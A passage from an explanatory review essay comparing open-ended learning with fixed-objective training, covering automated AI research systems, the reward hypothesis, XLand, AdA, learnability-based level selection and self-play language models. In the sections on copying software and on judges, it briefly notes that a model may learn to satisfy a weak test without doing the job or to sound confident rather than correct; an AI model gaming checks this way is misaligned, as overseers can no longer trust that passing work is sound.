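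In 2025, with the organisers' permission, the team submitted three of the AI's papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers they were judging came from an AI, but not which. One of the three received scores of 6, 7 and 6, high enough for acceptance, while the other two scored too low. The team then withdrew the successful paper, as planned.

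The workshop accepted 70 per cent of submissions, compared with 32 per cent at the main conference, and specifically invited negative results, which the successful paper reported. People gave the system the workshop's theme and picked the most promising work at each stage, but did not edit the papers. Lu and colleagues judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference. They list naive ideas, faulty code and inaccurate citations among the system's common failings.

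The AI Scientist therefore showed that a system could produce an acceptable minor paper without human editing, but because people did part of the selecting, it did not show that the system could recognise its own best work. Lu and colleagues also found that their automated reviewer gave papers higher scores when the system used newer language models, so the 2025 result is a poor guide to what such a system could do with later ones.

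### Recursive and its three benchmarks

Several people behind these ideas are now pursuing them at Recursive, a company that Richard Socher, Rocktäschel, Clune and others launched in May 2026 to build AI that improves itself. In his talk *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, Socher (2026) describes the larger ambition as a "Eureka machine" that would automate scientific discovery.

Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (11 June 2026) describes a system that proposes an idea, tests it and uses the result to choose the next experiment. It pursues many lines of research at once, combines promising ones, and checks that an apparent gain isn't a trick or a lucky run. Recursive reports that the system beat the previous best result on three benchmarks.

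| Task | Measure | Previous best | Recursive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the best small language model in five minutes on one graphics processor (NanoChat Autoresearch) | Prediction error in bits per byte (lower is better) | 0.9372 | 0.9109 |
| Train a small language model to a set standard (NanoGPT Speedrun) | Time (lower is better) | 79.7 seconds | 77.5 seconds |
| Speed up 235 small programs for graphics processors (SOL-ExecBench) | Average score, where 1 is the estimated hardware limit | 0.699 | 0.754 |

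Some of these margins look small, but the system was competing with methods that others had already worked hard to improve. Dozens of people and hundreds of their AI agents had contributed to the earlier record in the first task. Recursive also started its system from a much more basic program, with an error of 1.059, and the system reduced the error to 0.9344, slightly better than that record. The company notes that the system may not have discovered the techniques independently, because its language models may have learned many of them beforehand.

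These results improve the methods people use to build AI, and a system that kept making such improvements could speed up its own development. They are evidence for automated research, and perhaps for self-improvement, but weaker evidence for open-endedness. Recursive, rather than its system, chose all three tasks and measures, partly because the scores are clear and the experiments quick. The system follows many branches of research, as open-ended search does, but a high score doesn't show how much the branching contributed. Comparing the system with a version restricted to a single line of research would show this, as comparisons with restricted versions did for the Darwin Gödel Machine.

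It is also uncertain how far the discoveries will carry over to larger models. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs with 18 language models on a related speed contest, some lasting eight days. The company is not strongly convinced that methods found this way would scale up or that developers would use them in real training. Socher likewise distinguishes truly self-improving research systems from short, NanoChat-style optimisation runs. Stronger evidence of open-endedness would come from a system that chose its own research problems and whose answers kept leading it to problems people had not thought to set.

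## The case for keeping the objective fixed

Two groups of researchers hope to reach general intelligence with a fixed objective. Richard Sutton and David Silver, who did much to develop reinforcement learning, think that one unchanging reward can keep an agent learning forever if its world is much larger than the agent. Others, many of them at companies that build language models, think that prediction on human data followed by practice on a wide range of prepared tasks already produces general ability. The two groups disagree sharply. Sutton says language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

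### One reward in a rich world

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that intelligence and the abilities that make it up all serve to increase an agent's reward, so these abilities don't have to be trained separately. Its example is a squirrel that acts only to get as much food as possible. The squirrel needs perception to tell good nuts from bad ones, planning to decide where to bury them, memory to find them again, and some social intelligence to mislead other squirrels that might steal them.

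The reward can be trivial. Silver and colleagues, who include Sutton, imagine an agent that earns a point for every round pebble it collects. It could start by picking up pebbles on a beach. To collect more, it would have to learn about tides, drive vehicles, persuade people to help, cut its own pebbles from a quarry, and perhaps set up a company. On this view, the agent needs no task generator, because a complicated world already contains an enormous range of tasks and the reward gives the agent a reason to take them on.

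TechTalks' essay *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the hypothesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and complains that it comes with no specific evidence. The complaint is partly fair, since almost any ability can be explained afterwards as something that earned reward. The hypothesis also doesn't establish that an agent collecting pebbles on a beach would ever leave to open a quarry. The first steps towards a quarry bring in no pebbles, so the agent could get stuck, like the walkers that learned to stand still at the edge of a gap. Silver and colleagues conjecture that a powerful enough learner would get past such obstacles, but they don't prove it.

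### Why the learning might never end

An agent that has mastered Go has nothing left to learn about it, but an agent in the real world might never reach that point. According to the big world hypothesis, which Khurram Javed and Sutton set out in 2024, the world is so much bigger than the agent that the agent cannot store the best response to every situation.

A delivery robot with only enough memory for the streets of one district in a large city does best by learning the district it is working in and overwriting that knowledge when it moves to the next. It should therefore keep learning even if the city never changes. Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, describe the skill this takes as taking in, keeping and discarding the right information. They also point out that researchers test this skill in artificial environments that change in unnatural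 ways and don't reproduce the imbalance between a small agent and a big world.

A larger memory would help the robot, but it wouldn't remove the problem. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) argues that an agent is part of its environment, so the environment always has more capacity than any agent inside it.

In *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) make the idea of endless learning precise. They start with a set of fixed policies, such as every possible setting of a neural network's weights, and treat a learning agent as switching between them in response to experience. A problem counts as continual reinforcement learning if all of the best agents go on switching forever rather than eventually settling on one policy.

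In their example, the agent moves around a small grid that has ten versions, each with different walls and rewards. At every step there is a one in 1,000 chance that the version changes, and the agent can't see which one it is in. Abel and colleagues compared two learners that update their estimates of how good each action is. In simplified form, the update is

new estimate = old estimate + α × (latest result − old estimate).

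One learner kept its step size, α, at 0.1, while the other gradually reduced it to zero and so stopped learning. Over 250 runs, the learner that never stopped earned more reward on average, which Abel and colleagues call unsurprising. For example, if an action earns 0 on each of 1,000 tries and then, after a change, earns 1 every time, the correct estimate becomes 1, but a learner that has already stopped keeps its estimate near 0.

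| Tries since the change | Estimate with α fixed at 0.1 | Estimate with α = 1 ÷ (total tries so far) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

By the time the second learner is halfway to the right answer, the grid has probably changed again.

Whether a problem meets the definition depends on which fixed policies one starts with. A policy with enough memory to identify which version of the grid it is in could do well in all ten versions without further learning. Abel and colleagues reply that limits on memory and computation restrict which policies are available in practice, which makes the argument depend again on the size of the world.

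The example also shows that learning can be endless without being open-ended. The grid has only ten versions, so the agent spends most of its time relearning things it used to know. A big world would supply far more variety, but the need to keep adapting doesn't guarantee that an agent will produce anything new.

### Experience instead of human data

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that developers have used up most of the human data that could improve their models, and that such data cannot contain discoveries nobody has made. They propose that agents learn instead from the results of their own actions over months or years, with rewards based on measurable consequences rather than a person's opinion of an answer. A health assistant, for instance, might learn from its user's sleep and heart rate.

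The main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes mathematical proofs a computer can check. It started with about 100,000 proofs based on human work and generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning. This greatly reduced its reliance on human data, though it still needed people's proofs to start.

The reward in this essay is less fixed than the one in *Reward is enough*. A user would state a goal, and a neural network would turn the relevant measurements into a single number, which would serve as the reward. If the results were disappointing, the user's feedback would be used to adjust the network. The reward can therefore change, although the overall aim is still to satisfy the user.

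Sutton's OaK architecture, short for Options and Knowledge, is a proposal for how an agent could build up abilities from experience. NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of a talk by Sutton, explains that every part of the agent learns continually and that each weight has its own learning rate, which the agent also learns. The agent forms new concepts in five steps, illustrated here with a door:

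1. It constructs a feature, such as a signal that the door is open.
2. It sets itself the subtask of making that feature true.
3. It learns an option, meaning a policy for the subtask together with a rule for when to stop.
4. It learns a model of what usually happens when it follows the option.
5. It plans with the model, so it can think of opening the door as one move instead of hundreds of small ones.

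The agent can then use the results to form new features, and the cycle repeats. An OaK agent therefore invents its own goals, much as autotelic agents do, but those goals remain tied to the main reward. Sutton and colleagues define a subtask's score in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) as the ordinary reward collected along the way plus a bonus for the feature at the end. An agent trained this way has a reason to open the door, but also a reason not to break it down if damage reduces reward.

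OaK is still a plan for an agent, with important parts missing. *Rich Sutton's OaK Architecture Summary* (2025), a personal summary of one of Sutton's talks, lists two of them: reliable continual learning in deep neural networks, and a good way to generate useful features from scratch. Sutton has since called networks' tendency to forget old skills "totally curable". Sutton and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to pursue these ideas. According to The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack*, the company aims to build an agent that keeps learning in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses.

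### Silver's company

Silver left Google DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence, which was formed in November 2025 (Fortune, 2026). The company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation, the largest seed investment ever in Europe, according to Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (2026). In June it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing. Three of the cofounders it added in September had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which beat leading human players at StarCraft II.

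Ineffable plans to build what it calls a superlearner. Writing for Sequoia, an investor in Ineffable, Huang and Lin say in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the system will discover all knowledge through its own experience, starting with basic motor skills and without pre-training. Silver compares human data to a fossil fuel and wants a system that can "learn and learn and learn forever", as quoted in WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*.

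So far the company has shown investors a plan and assembled a strong team, but no experimental result appears to be public. The best evidence for the plan is Silver's earlier work. AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became stronger than any person. But those games have exact rules, a perfect simulator and an undisputed winner. A superlearner in a less orderly world would have to discover language and science without any of those advantages, and AlphaZero's success gives little indication of how long that would take.

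### Can one number express every goal?

An objection from mathematics is that some tasks cannot be written as a single reward. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves this for Markov rewards, which depend only on the agent's present situation and action, not on what it did earlier. Satinder Singh and Doina Precup, who co-wrote *Reward is enough* with two others, also worked on this proof. In one example, a robot passes through two rooms and presses a red or a blue button in each. People want it to press each colour once, in either order. A Markov reward cannot express this task because the reward for the second press cannot depend on which button the robot pressed first.

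| Buttons pressed | Total reward | Do people want it? |
|---|---|---|
| Red, then blue | R1 + B2 | Yes |
| Blue, then red | B1 + R2 | Yes |
| Red, then red | R1 + R2 | No |
| Blue, then blue | B1 + B2 | No |

Together, the two wanted routes contain the same four rewards as the two unwanted ones, so both pairs have the same average total. If the wanted routes tie for the highest total, the unwanted routes must have that total too, and the robot has no reason to avoid them.

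Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable behaviour in small environments, and under nearly all the conditions they tried, some of the sets had no matching reward. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. People who don't know what kind of environment an agent will face may therefore be unable to write the right reward in advance.

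The robot's problem disappears if it can see which button it pressed first. Being in the second room after pressing red then counts as a different situation from being there after pressing blue, and each can have its own rewards. The proof therefore applies only to rewards that ignore the past.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when a single Markov reward is enough. Four of their five conditions are standard requirements for rational preferences:

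- The agent can compare any two outcomes.
- Its preferences don't run in a circle.
- Its choice between two outcomes doesn't change when both are mixed with the same chance of a third.
- Given a best, a middle and a worst outcome, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.

The fifth condition concerns time. Putting the same experience in front of two possible futures may shrink the difference between them, but it may not reverse which one is better. Preferences that satisfy all five conditions can be expressed by the rule

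value of a step and what follows = reward for the step + γ × value of what follows,

where γ is a number from 0 to 1 that can vary with the step. Preferences that break any of the conditions can't. The button task breaks the fifth, because blue is the better second choice after red and the worse one after blue. Bowling and colleagues have published a version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step.

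Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, object that intelligent agents have to balance several goals. Silver and colleagues had suggested adding the goals together with weights, but a weighted sum can miss good compromises. Suppose one plan scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, a second scores 0 for speed and 10 for safety, and a third scores 4 on both. If the weights add up to one, the better of the first two plans always gets at least 5 and the third gets 4, so no choice of weights will select the third plan, even if it is the one people want.

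A designer could solve this case by rewarding the lower of the two scores, which is still a single number. Strict priorities are harder. Vamplew and colleagues point out that if no gain in speed can make up for any loss of safety, no single number can represent the preference. They also argue that an agent with one combined reward has no information to help it adapt when its goals change, whereas an agent that tracks each goal separately can adapt almost at once. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) finds that a single Markov reward can't express most tasks with several objectives, or most tasks in which the agent must take account of risk.

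Vamplew and colleagues accept that a single reward can produce some abilities, including learning and imitation, and that evolution optimises only for reproductive fitness, even though the animals it produced have many separate drives. Silver and Sutton can therefore reasonably reply that their argument needs only one reward that leads to general intelligence in a rich enough world, and collecting pebbles is easy to express as a reward. The objection that some goals can't be expressed this way is stronger against *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, where users are supposed to set the agents' goals, because people's goals often involve priorities and compromises.

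### How different is this from open-ended learning?

The two sides state nearly the same ambitions. *The Superlearner*, by Index Ventures, another of Ineffable's investors, predicts that Ineffable's system will "endlessly discover knowledge and skills", which would be a good definition of open-ended learning. Both sides also cite evolution. Sutton and Silver can point to its single criterion of reproductive success, while supporters of open-ended learning can point out that it never had a particular organism as its target.

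With a fixed reward, a new skill is worth keeping if it helps the agent increase its reward. POET and novelty search also keep possible stepping stones that don't improve any score at the time. A fixed objective can still lead the search into a dead end in a rich world, which may even contain more dead ends.

How far OaK avoids the danger depends on how it chooses features. An agent that practised subtasks for all kinds of features, without first checking whether they were useful, would explore much as an open-ended system does. An agent that kept only features that soon raised its reward would discard many stepping stones. Nobody has solved the problem of generating features, so OaK could turn out to be either similar to open-ended learning or very different from it.

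Supporters of fixed objectives and supporters of open-ended learning would also disagree about when a system had failed. An agent might settle into a routine in which it adapts to small changes but invents nothing new. If that routine maximised its reward, the agent would have met a fixed objective, but a supporter of open-ended learning would say it had failed because it had stopped progressing.

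### Human data first, then prepared tasks

Supporters of training on fixed tasks see no need to start from scratch, since pre-training already gives a model broad knowledge that it can learn to use through practice. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken of Anthropic argued that existing algorithms could automate white-collar work, given enough of the right data.

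In *The Upcoming GPT-3 Moment for RL* (2025), Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil of the company Mechanize expect models trained with reinforcement learning to handle new jobs from a few examples once they practise in thousands of varied environments instead of a few. They compare this to the change that came with GPT-3. Developers had usually trained a language model separately for each job, but GPT-3 learned from a much wider range of text and could attempt new jobs after seeing a few examples. They estimate that the same change in reinforcement learning would require training on tasks that would take people about 10,000 years in total.

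People could not write that many tasks from scratch, so Barnett and colleagues propose using software that already exists:

1. Developers choose a program, such as a simple command-line tool, and write a detailed description of what it does.
2. The model has to write its own version from the description.
3. A grader runs both programs on the same inputs and compares the outputs.
4. The model gets a reward if its program behaves like the original.

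When the task is to copy existing software, the original program supplies the right answers, which makes checking easy. Barnett and colleagues admit that thorough tests are still hard to write and that copying software is an artificial exercise. A model may also learn to satisfy a weak test without doing the job properly. Mathematical proofs written in Lean get a stricter check, because the computer accepts a proof only if every step follows, although someone still has to make sure that the formal statement matches the intended problem.

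Advocates of a fixed objective can argue that the list of training tasks only has to be broad enough for the model to pick up habits that work elsewhere, such as breaking a problem into parts, checking results and recovering from mistakes. This is their answer to the complaint that nobody can list everything a general agent will need to practise. Experiments on held-out tasks can test whether a given list is broad enough.

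Some people who expect progress from scale also expect it from other sources. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) lists scaling up models and data as one of four paths from general intelligence to superintelligence. The others are new technological paradigms, better coordination between agents, and recursive self-improvement.

### The mathematical results of 2026

The strongest evidence that models can go beyond their training data comes from mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The proof shows that a fluid's speed can become infinite under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, and a computer has checked it, according to Live Science (2026), in *Why would you ruin your career?*

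In December, Anthropic released a five-page paper by its model Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem is whether every operator of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller part of the space into itself, and Claude constructed one that doesn't. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), an article on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that an internal model found the argument and that a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

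The models could not have copied either answer from their training text. But some of the credit for the Navier–Stokes proof is in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen the work. If Buckmaster is right, people supplied an important idea and the agents carried it through. That would still be a remarkable achievement, but weaker evidence that the agents can find a new approach themselves.

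Hughes and colleagues predicted in 2024 that scaling up training on passively collected data would soon level off. Developers have since added reinforcement learning on prepared tasks, much longer reasoning before each answer, and large teams of agents that search in parallel. The mathematical results relied on more than passive data, so they don't contradict the prediction. They also don't show that open-ended learning was what was missing, because a proof checker gives the same kind of fixed, reliable reward that supporters of prepared tasks want.

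Supporters of open-ended learning can fairly reply that people posed both problems. Mathematicians had already decided that these questions were important, stated them precisely and worked on them for decades. A system that can answer such questions may still be poor at noticing which question to ask next. This reply has limits, because writing a long proof also involves inventing intermediate questions and deciding which are worth answering. But those questions all serve a goal that someone else chose, and a checker can confirm when the work is finished, which is a clearer signal than most other subjects offer.

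### Unevenness on easy questions

General ability should also include things that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly and colleagues (2026) at Google, contains 544 such questions, built from ones that at least one model had got wrong. On a single try, the five best of 18 models answered between 96 and 98 per cent correctly. When a model had to be right on every repeated try and every slightly altered version of a question, the average for those five fell to 86 per cent.

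Part of that fall is to be expected, because occasional slips could produce a similar drop even if the model lacked no ability. A model with an independent 97 per cent chance of success on each attempt would get five in a row right only 86 per cent of the time. The kinds of mistake are more informative. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with those questions than with text. Kelly and colleagues conclude that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide how badly it can fail.

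Some models can contribute to research mathematics but still misread a simple picture, so their abilities are uneven. Supporters of fixed tasks would treat this as a gap in the task list and add more visual tasks. That may well work, but someone has to find the gap first. An open-ended system is supposed to find such gaps by itself, though one that generated its tasks mainly in text could miss this one too.

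## Do self-renewing task supplies produce more general agents?

Researchers can test whether tasks that adapt to the agent make it more general than fixed tasks do. They train two copies of the same agent with the same amount of computation. One copy practises tasks that suit its current ability, while the other practises tasks from a fixed list or tasks chosen at random. Both copies then attempt tasks that neither has practised. If the first copy does better, adapting the tasks has made it more general, at least within the kind of world the tests cover.

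Selecting tasks takes extra computation, though, because the system usually has to test candidates on the agent to find suitable ones. Two runs with the same number of training steps may therefore use different amounts of computation. A random generator also never runs out of tasks. If an agent becomes more capable after practising on billions of random tasks, the improvement comes from their variety, so the result also supports broad fixed-task training.

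### XLand

DeepMind ran the first large test. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) trained agents in XLand, a simulated 3D world where each task combines a landscape, a goal for each player and a set of other players. A goal might be to hold a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. The agent receives a first-person camera view and its own goal, but not the other players' goals. It earns a point for each time step in which its goal is met, up to 900. Landscapes of nine by nine tiles alone have more than 10¹⁶ possible layouts, and there are more than 10³⁷ possible two-player games.

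The task generator proposed random tasks and tested each one with ten attempts by the agent and ten by a player that acted at random. A task entered training only if it met three conditions:

- The agent seldom got a high score.
- The agent usually beat the random player by a set margin.
- The random player did badly.

Each agent in a population had its own thresholds, which changed during training. When one agent outperformed another on every measure, the system replaced the weaker agent with a copy of the stronger one and slightly altered the copy's thresholds. There were five generations, and each new one learned partly by imitating the best agent from the previous generation.

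The final agent earned some reward on 95 per cent of the 11,746 held-out test tasks, and on every task that remained after Stooke and colleagues excluded those that a person could not solve either. This standard is easy to meet, since a single point counts. On 42 hand-designed tasks, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag, the agent averaged 585 points, at least 65 per cent of the best possible score.

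Stooke and colleagues tested the method without task selection, leaving everything else unchanged. After 20 billion training steps, the score for the agent's weaker games was about 65 per cent lower. Removing the population of agents instead lowered it by about 20 per cent. Selection clearly mattered in XLand, but the runs were matched only by training steps, and those with selection may have used more computation because each candidate task needed 20 test attempts. The researchers also kept some control over what counted as progress, since the population's thresholds evolved according to scores on a validation set that the researchers had generated in much the same way as the final test.

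### AdA and the comparison with people

Two years later, another DeepMind team (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) tested whether an agent could learn an unfamiliar task within minutes. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* extended XLand with rules that the player may have to discover. In one task, the player has to hold a black cube, but none exists at the start. The player has to create one by bringing the right pair of objects together, and combining the wrong pair destroys the ingredients.

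AdA (Adaptive Agent) gets several trials at each task. The world resets between trials, but the agent remembers what happened. Its network weights stay the same during the test, so any improvement comes from that memory. AdA improved with extra trials on more than 80 per cent of 1,000 held-out tasks.

The main version of AdA trained for 100 billion steps, or more than a century of play at normal speed. Training it and an earlier agent that served as its teacher took about five weeks on 64 specialised processors. The tasks came from a pool of 25 billion, made by combining 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games. The team generated this pool before training, so the supply was finite, and only the choice of tasks from it adapted to the agent.

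Bauer and colleagues compared three ways of choosing tasks from the pool: random choice, a filter like XLand's, and prioritized level replay, which repeats tasks with high estimated regret. Both adaptive methods did much better than random choice on held-out tasks. They also improved faster for a given amount of computation, which makes this a closer test of the question than the XLand experiment. Each method was run only once for the comparison, though the team reports that results varied little between runs.

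In a separate experiment, agents whose training tasks were drawn from a pool of 25 billion did better than otherwise identical agents with a pool of 200 million, especially on the tasks they found hardest. The larger of the two networks tested gained more from the bigger pool. Both pools used the same selection method, so the improvement came from the greater variety of tasks. However, adding more tasks of the same kind may not be enough. When every task took place in one empty room, performance fell once networks passed a certain size, but when the landscapes varied, it kept rising with network size. The agents in that comparison had different teachers, which could explain some of the difference.

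In the comparison with people, 100 players completed 23 practice tasks and then attempted 30 hand-designed tasks. Both AdA and the players improved with more trials, and AdA improved at least as quickly on most tasks. AdA could not solve a task that required using one object as a tool to move another, a situation that hardly ever occurs in XLand. The players failed some tasks that AdA solved, probably because the controls were difficult, and they also reported lag.

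AdA therefore adapted to new XLand tasks about as quickly as people did. But it had practised in XLand for the equivalent of a century, while the human players drew on what they had learned elsewhere in life. The tool task suggests that AdA's ability was largely limited to situations similar to those in its training.

### When random tasks do just as well

In later experiments, popular methods for selecting training levels sometimes gave no benefit. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) trained simulated robots to reach a goal without hitting obstacles, using distance sensors that revealed only part of the map. With several robots at once, neither prioritized level replay nor ACCEL, which edits useful levels, did better than training on random levels.

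To find out why, Rutherford and colleagues collected 2,500 levels for a single robot, from ones it never solved to ones it always solved, and compared each level's estimated regret with the robot's success rate. One common estimate rose slightly with the success rate and did not identify the levels that the robot solved only some of the time. Another identified them weakly, but was so noisy that it was also high on levels the robot had already mastered. This is probably because both estimates depend on the robot's prediction of its own future reward, which is unreliable when the robot can see so little.

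Their alternative measures success directly. If p is the share of attempts in which the agent solves a level, the level's score is

learnability = p × (1 − p).

The first factor is the agent's chance of a successful attempt to learn from, and the second is how much it could still improve.

| Success rate, p | Room to improve, 1 − p | Learnability, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
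| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

A level that the agent solves half the time scores nearly three times as high as one it solves 10% or 90% of the time. An impossible level scores zero without anyone having to identify it. A solvable level that the agent has never solved also scores zero, even though its true regret is at its maximum. The score therefore favours steady progress over the hardest unsolved problems.

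In the standard settings, the system tests the agent on 5,000 random levels and stores the 1,000 with the highest scores. For the next 50 training updates, half the levels come from this store and half are new random ones. The system then tests the agent on another 5,000 random levels, because the agent's success rates have changed.

Rutherford and colleagues tested the method in four simulated settings. In two of them, they gave it fewer training updates to offset the time it spent testing levels. In the third, the extra testing took negligible time. In the fourth, which had several robots, they matched only the number of updates, so the result is weaker evidence of how the method performs with equal computation.

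In their main test, they generated 10,000 random solvable levels, found the ones on which each agent did worst, and ran it on those again so that a few unlucky attempts would not distort the result. Agents trained by learnability did better on their worst levels than agents trained by the older methods or on random levels. With a single robot, however, all the methods had similar average success across the full set. In simple grid mazes, most methods also did about equally well on layouts designed by people. Training by learnability mainly helped agents avoid bad failures, which an average can hide.

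In the single-robot test, choosing levels by regret worked about as well as choosing them by learnability when regret was calculated exactly and only levels known to have solutions were included. Without the restriction to solvable levels, the exact-regret method did poorly because it kept choosing impossible ones. Outside an experiment, a level's exact regret and whether it can be solved are seldom known.

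AdA's success with prioritized level replay does not contradict these findings. AdA's designers adapted the method to score only the last trial of each task, after the agent had had time to explore, because errors in earlier trials may mean only that it is still exploring. The two projects also used very different worlds. Together, their results suggest that the benefit of adaptive selection depends heavily on how well the system recognises useful tasks.

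The learnability score applies only to tasks that the agent either solves or fails, in worlds where the same action always has the same effect. It also needs a fast simulator, since the agent must attempt thousands of levels it may never train on. Rutherford and colleagues add that random generation may stop working in a very large space of possible levels, where few candidates would be valid.

### A wider range of physical tasks

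A stronger test of generality would include tasks that look less alike. *Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) builds a two-dimensional physics world from circles, polygons, joints and thrusters. The goal is always to make a green shape touch a blue one while keeping it away from red ones, but a task can involve walking, landing a spacecraft, grasping an object or playing pinball.

Matthews and colleagues generated tens of millions of random levels and kept 74 hand-made levels for testing. In preliminary experiments, prioritized level replay and ACCEL again did no better than random selection, so the main experiments selected levels by learnability. After training on small levels, the agent solved most of the small test levels on the first attempt. It solved fewer of the medium-sized ones, and its progress on large levels was slow and uneven. The researchers suspect that more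 of the large random levels were impossible, which left the agent fewer useful levels to practise on.

General training also helped when the agent later practised one difficult level. It needed far less practice than a new agent and solved some levels on which a new agent made no progress. POET also solved terrains that direct training could not, but here a single agent carried its experience from one kind of problem to another. This comparison leaves out the general agent's earlier training, which took 5 billion interactions and makes sense only if it helps with many later tasks.

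The hand-made levels were new to the agent, but the random generator could in principle have produced them. Success on them therefore shows that the agent can handle new combinations of familiar parts, but not whether it could handle a new kind of object or a different goal.

Pantè and colleagues' 2026 StarCraft results are also mixed, with a clear advantage over random choice on only one map. Across these studies, varied practice has helped more consistently than any particular way of choosing what to practice.

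### Language models that write their own problems

In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one pre-trained model proposes programming problems and solves them, and reinforcement learning improves it at both. To propose a problem, the model is given a few earlier ones and writes a short program with an input. A computer runs the program to check that it works, is safe and always gives the same result. The program's output then serves as a reliable answer, so no one has to write one.

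Suppose the program doubles a number and adds one. It can give rise to three kinds of problem:

| The solver gets | The solver has to find | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| The program and the input 3 | The output | 7 |
| The program and the output 7 | An input that produces it | 3 |
| Examples such as 1 → 3 and 3 → 7, with a description | A program that fits | Double the number and add one |

Valid problems go into a store, from which the proposer draws examples for its next attempt. The proposer's reward is zero for a problem that the solver always or never gets right, and otherwise 1 − p, where p is the solver's success rate. A problem that the solver gets right one time in ten therefore gives a reward of 0.9. This favours difficult problems more strongly than learnability does, which would give the same problem 0.09 and is highest for problems that the solver gets right half the time.

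The resulting models did better overall on coding and mathematics benchmarks than comparable models trained on tens of thousands of problems prepared by people. This is good evidence that a model can improve without a human-written problem set, but weaker evidence that self-made problems are better, because the other models came from different projects with different training methods. A comparison at equal computation would require training the same model both ways.

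R-Zero, also from 2025, extends the idea to questions whose answers a computer cannot check by running a program. One copy of a language model, the challenger, writes mathematical questions, and another copy, the solver, answers each several times. The system treats the most common answer as correct. The challenger's reward is highest when about half the solver's answers match that answer, which is also where learnability is highest.

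The weakness is that the solver's majority answer can be wrong. R-Zero's benchmark scores rose over three rounds, but as the questions became harder, the accuracy of the majority answers it learned from fell from 79 to 63 per cent. A supply of problems can therefore keep growing while its value for training declines. Absolute Zero avoids this decline in accuracy because running a program gives the right output however hard the problem is, but that restricts it to problems that a program can express.

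Later systems use other sources of correction. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains a proposer and a solver on questions that require searching for information, sometimes in several steps. Both start from the same language model, and neither uses training questions or answers written by people. The two take turns training. As the solver improves, the proposer gets less reward for simple questions, which pushes it towards questions that need longer chains of reasoning. The search results bring in outside information, so the solver doesn't have to rely only on what the model already contains.

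*G-Zero* (2026) applies self-play to open-ended writing, where there may be no single correct answer. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the challenger and solver. A judge could make many more kinds of problem usable, but its mistakes would reward bad answers, as R-Zero's wrong majority answers do. For example, if it consistently scored confident answers above correct ones, the solver would learn to sound confident.

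### What the starting model already knows

The phrase "zero data" in several of these papers' titles refers only to the later stage of training. The language model's original training text included code and worked mathematical problems. Writing and solving new problems could teach the model new methods, or it could make the model more reliable at using methods it had already learned. Higher benchmark scores are compatible with both explanations.

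The agents in XLand and Kinetix had no such head start, so it is easier to trace their abilities to their training. But their tests used the same kinds of objects and controls as their training. Language models face a much wider range of tests, and it is correspondingly harder to tell which part of their training prepared them.

A better experiment would give three copies of one language model the same amount of computation, including any used to write and check problems. The first would train on problems that adapted to its progress. The second would train on problems chosen at random from the same generator. The third would train on problems prepared by people, excluding those it always or never solved, since developers already adjust their task lists in this way. Testing all three on subjects absent from their training would help separate the effect of adaptation from those of variety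 and extra practice. Repeating the experiment with a weaker starting model would show how much the result depended on the model's initial abilities.

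## Do open-ended systems keep going or level off?

Adapting tasks to an agent may help it for a while but not keep it improving forever. Nobody has yet built an artificial system that demonstrably keeps producing new things without end. Several systems meant to do so have levelled off, continuing to run but producing little that was new. The cause may lie in the world, the learner, or the source of new ideas, and each calls for a different remedy.

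### Worlds with too little in them

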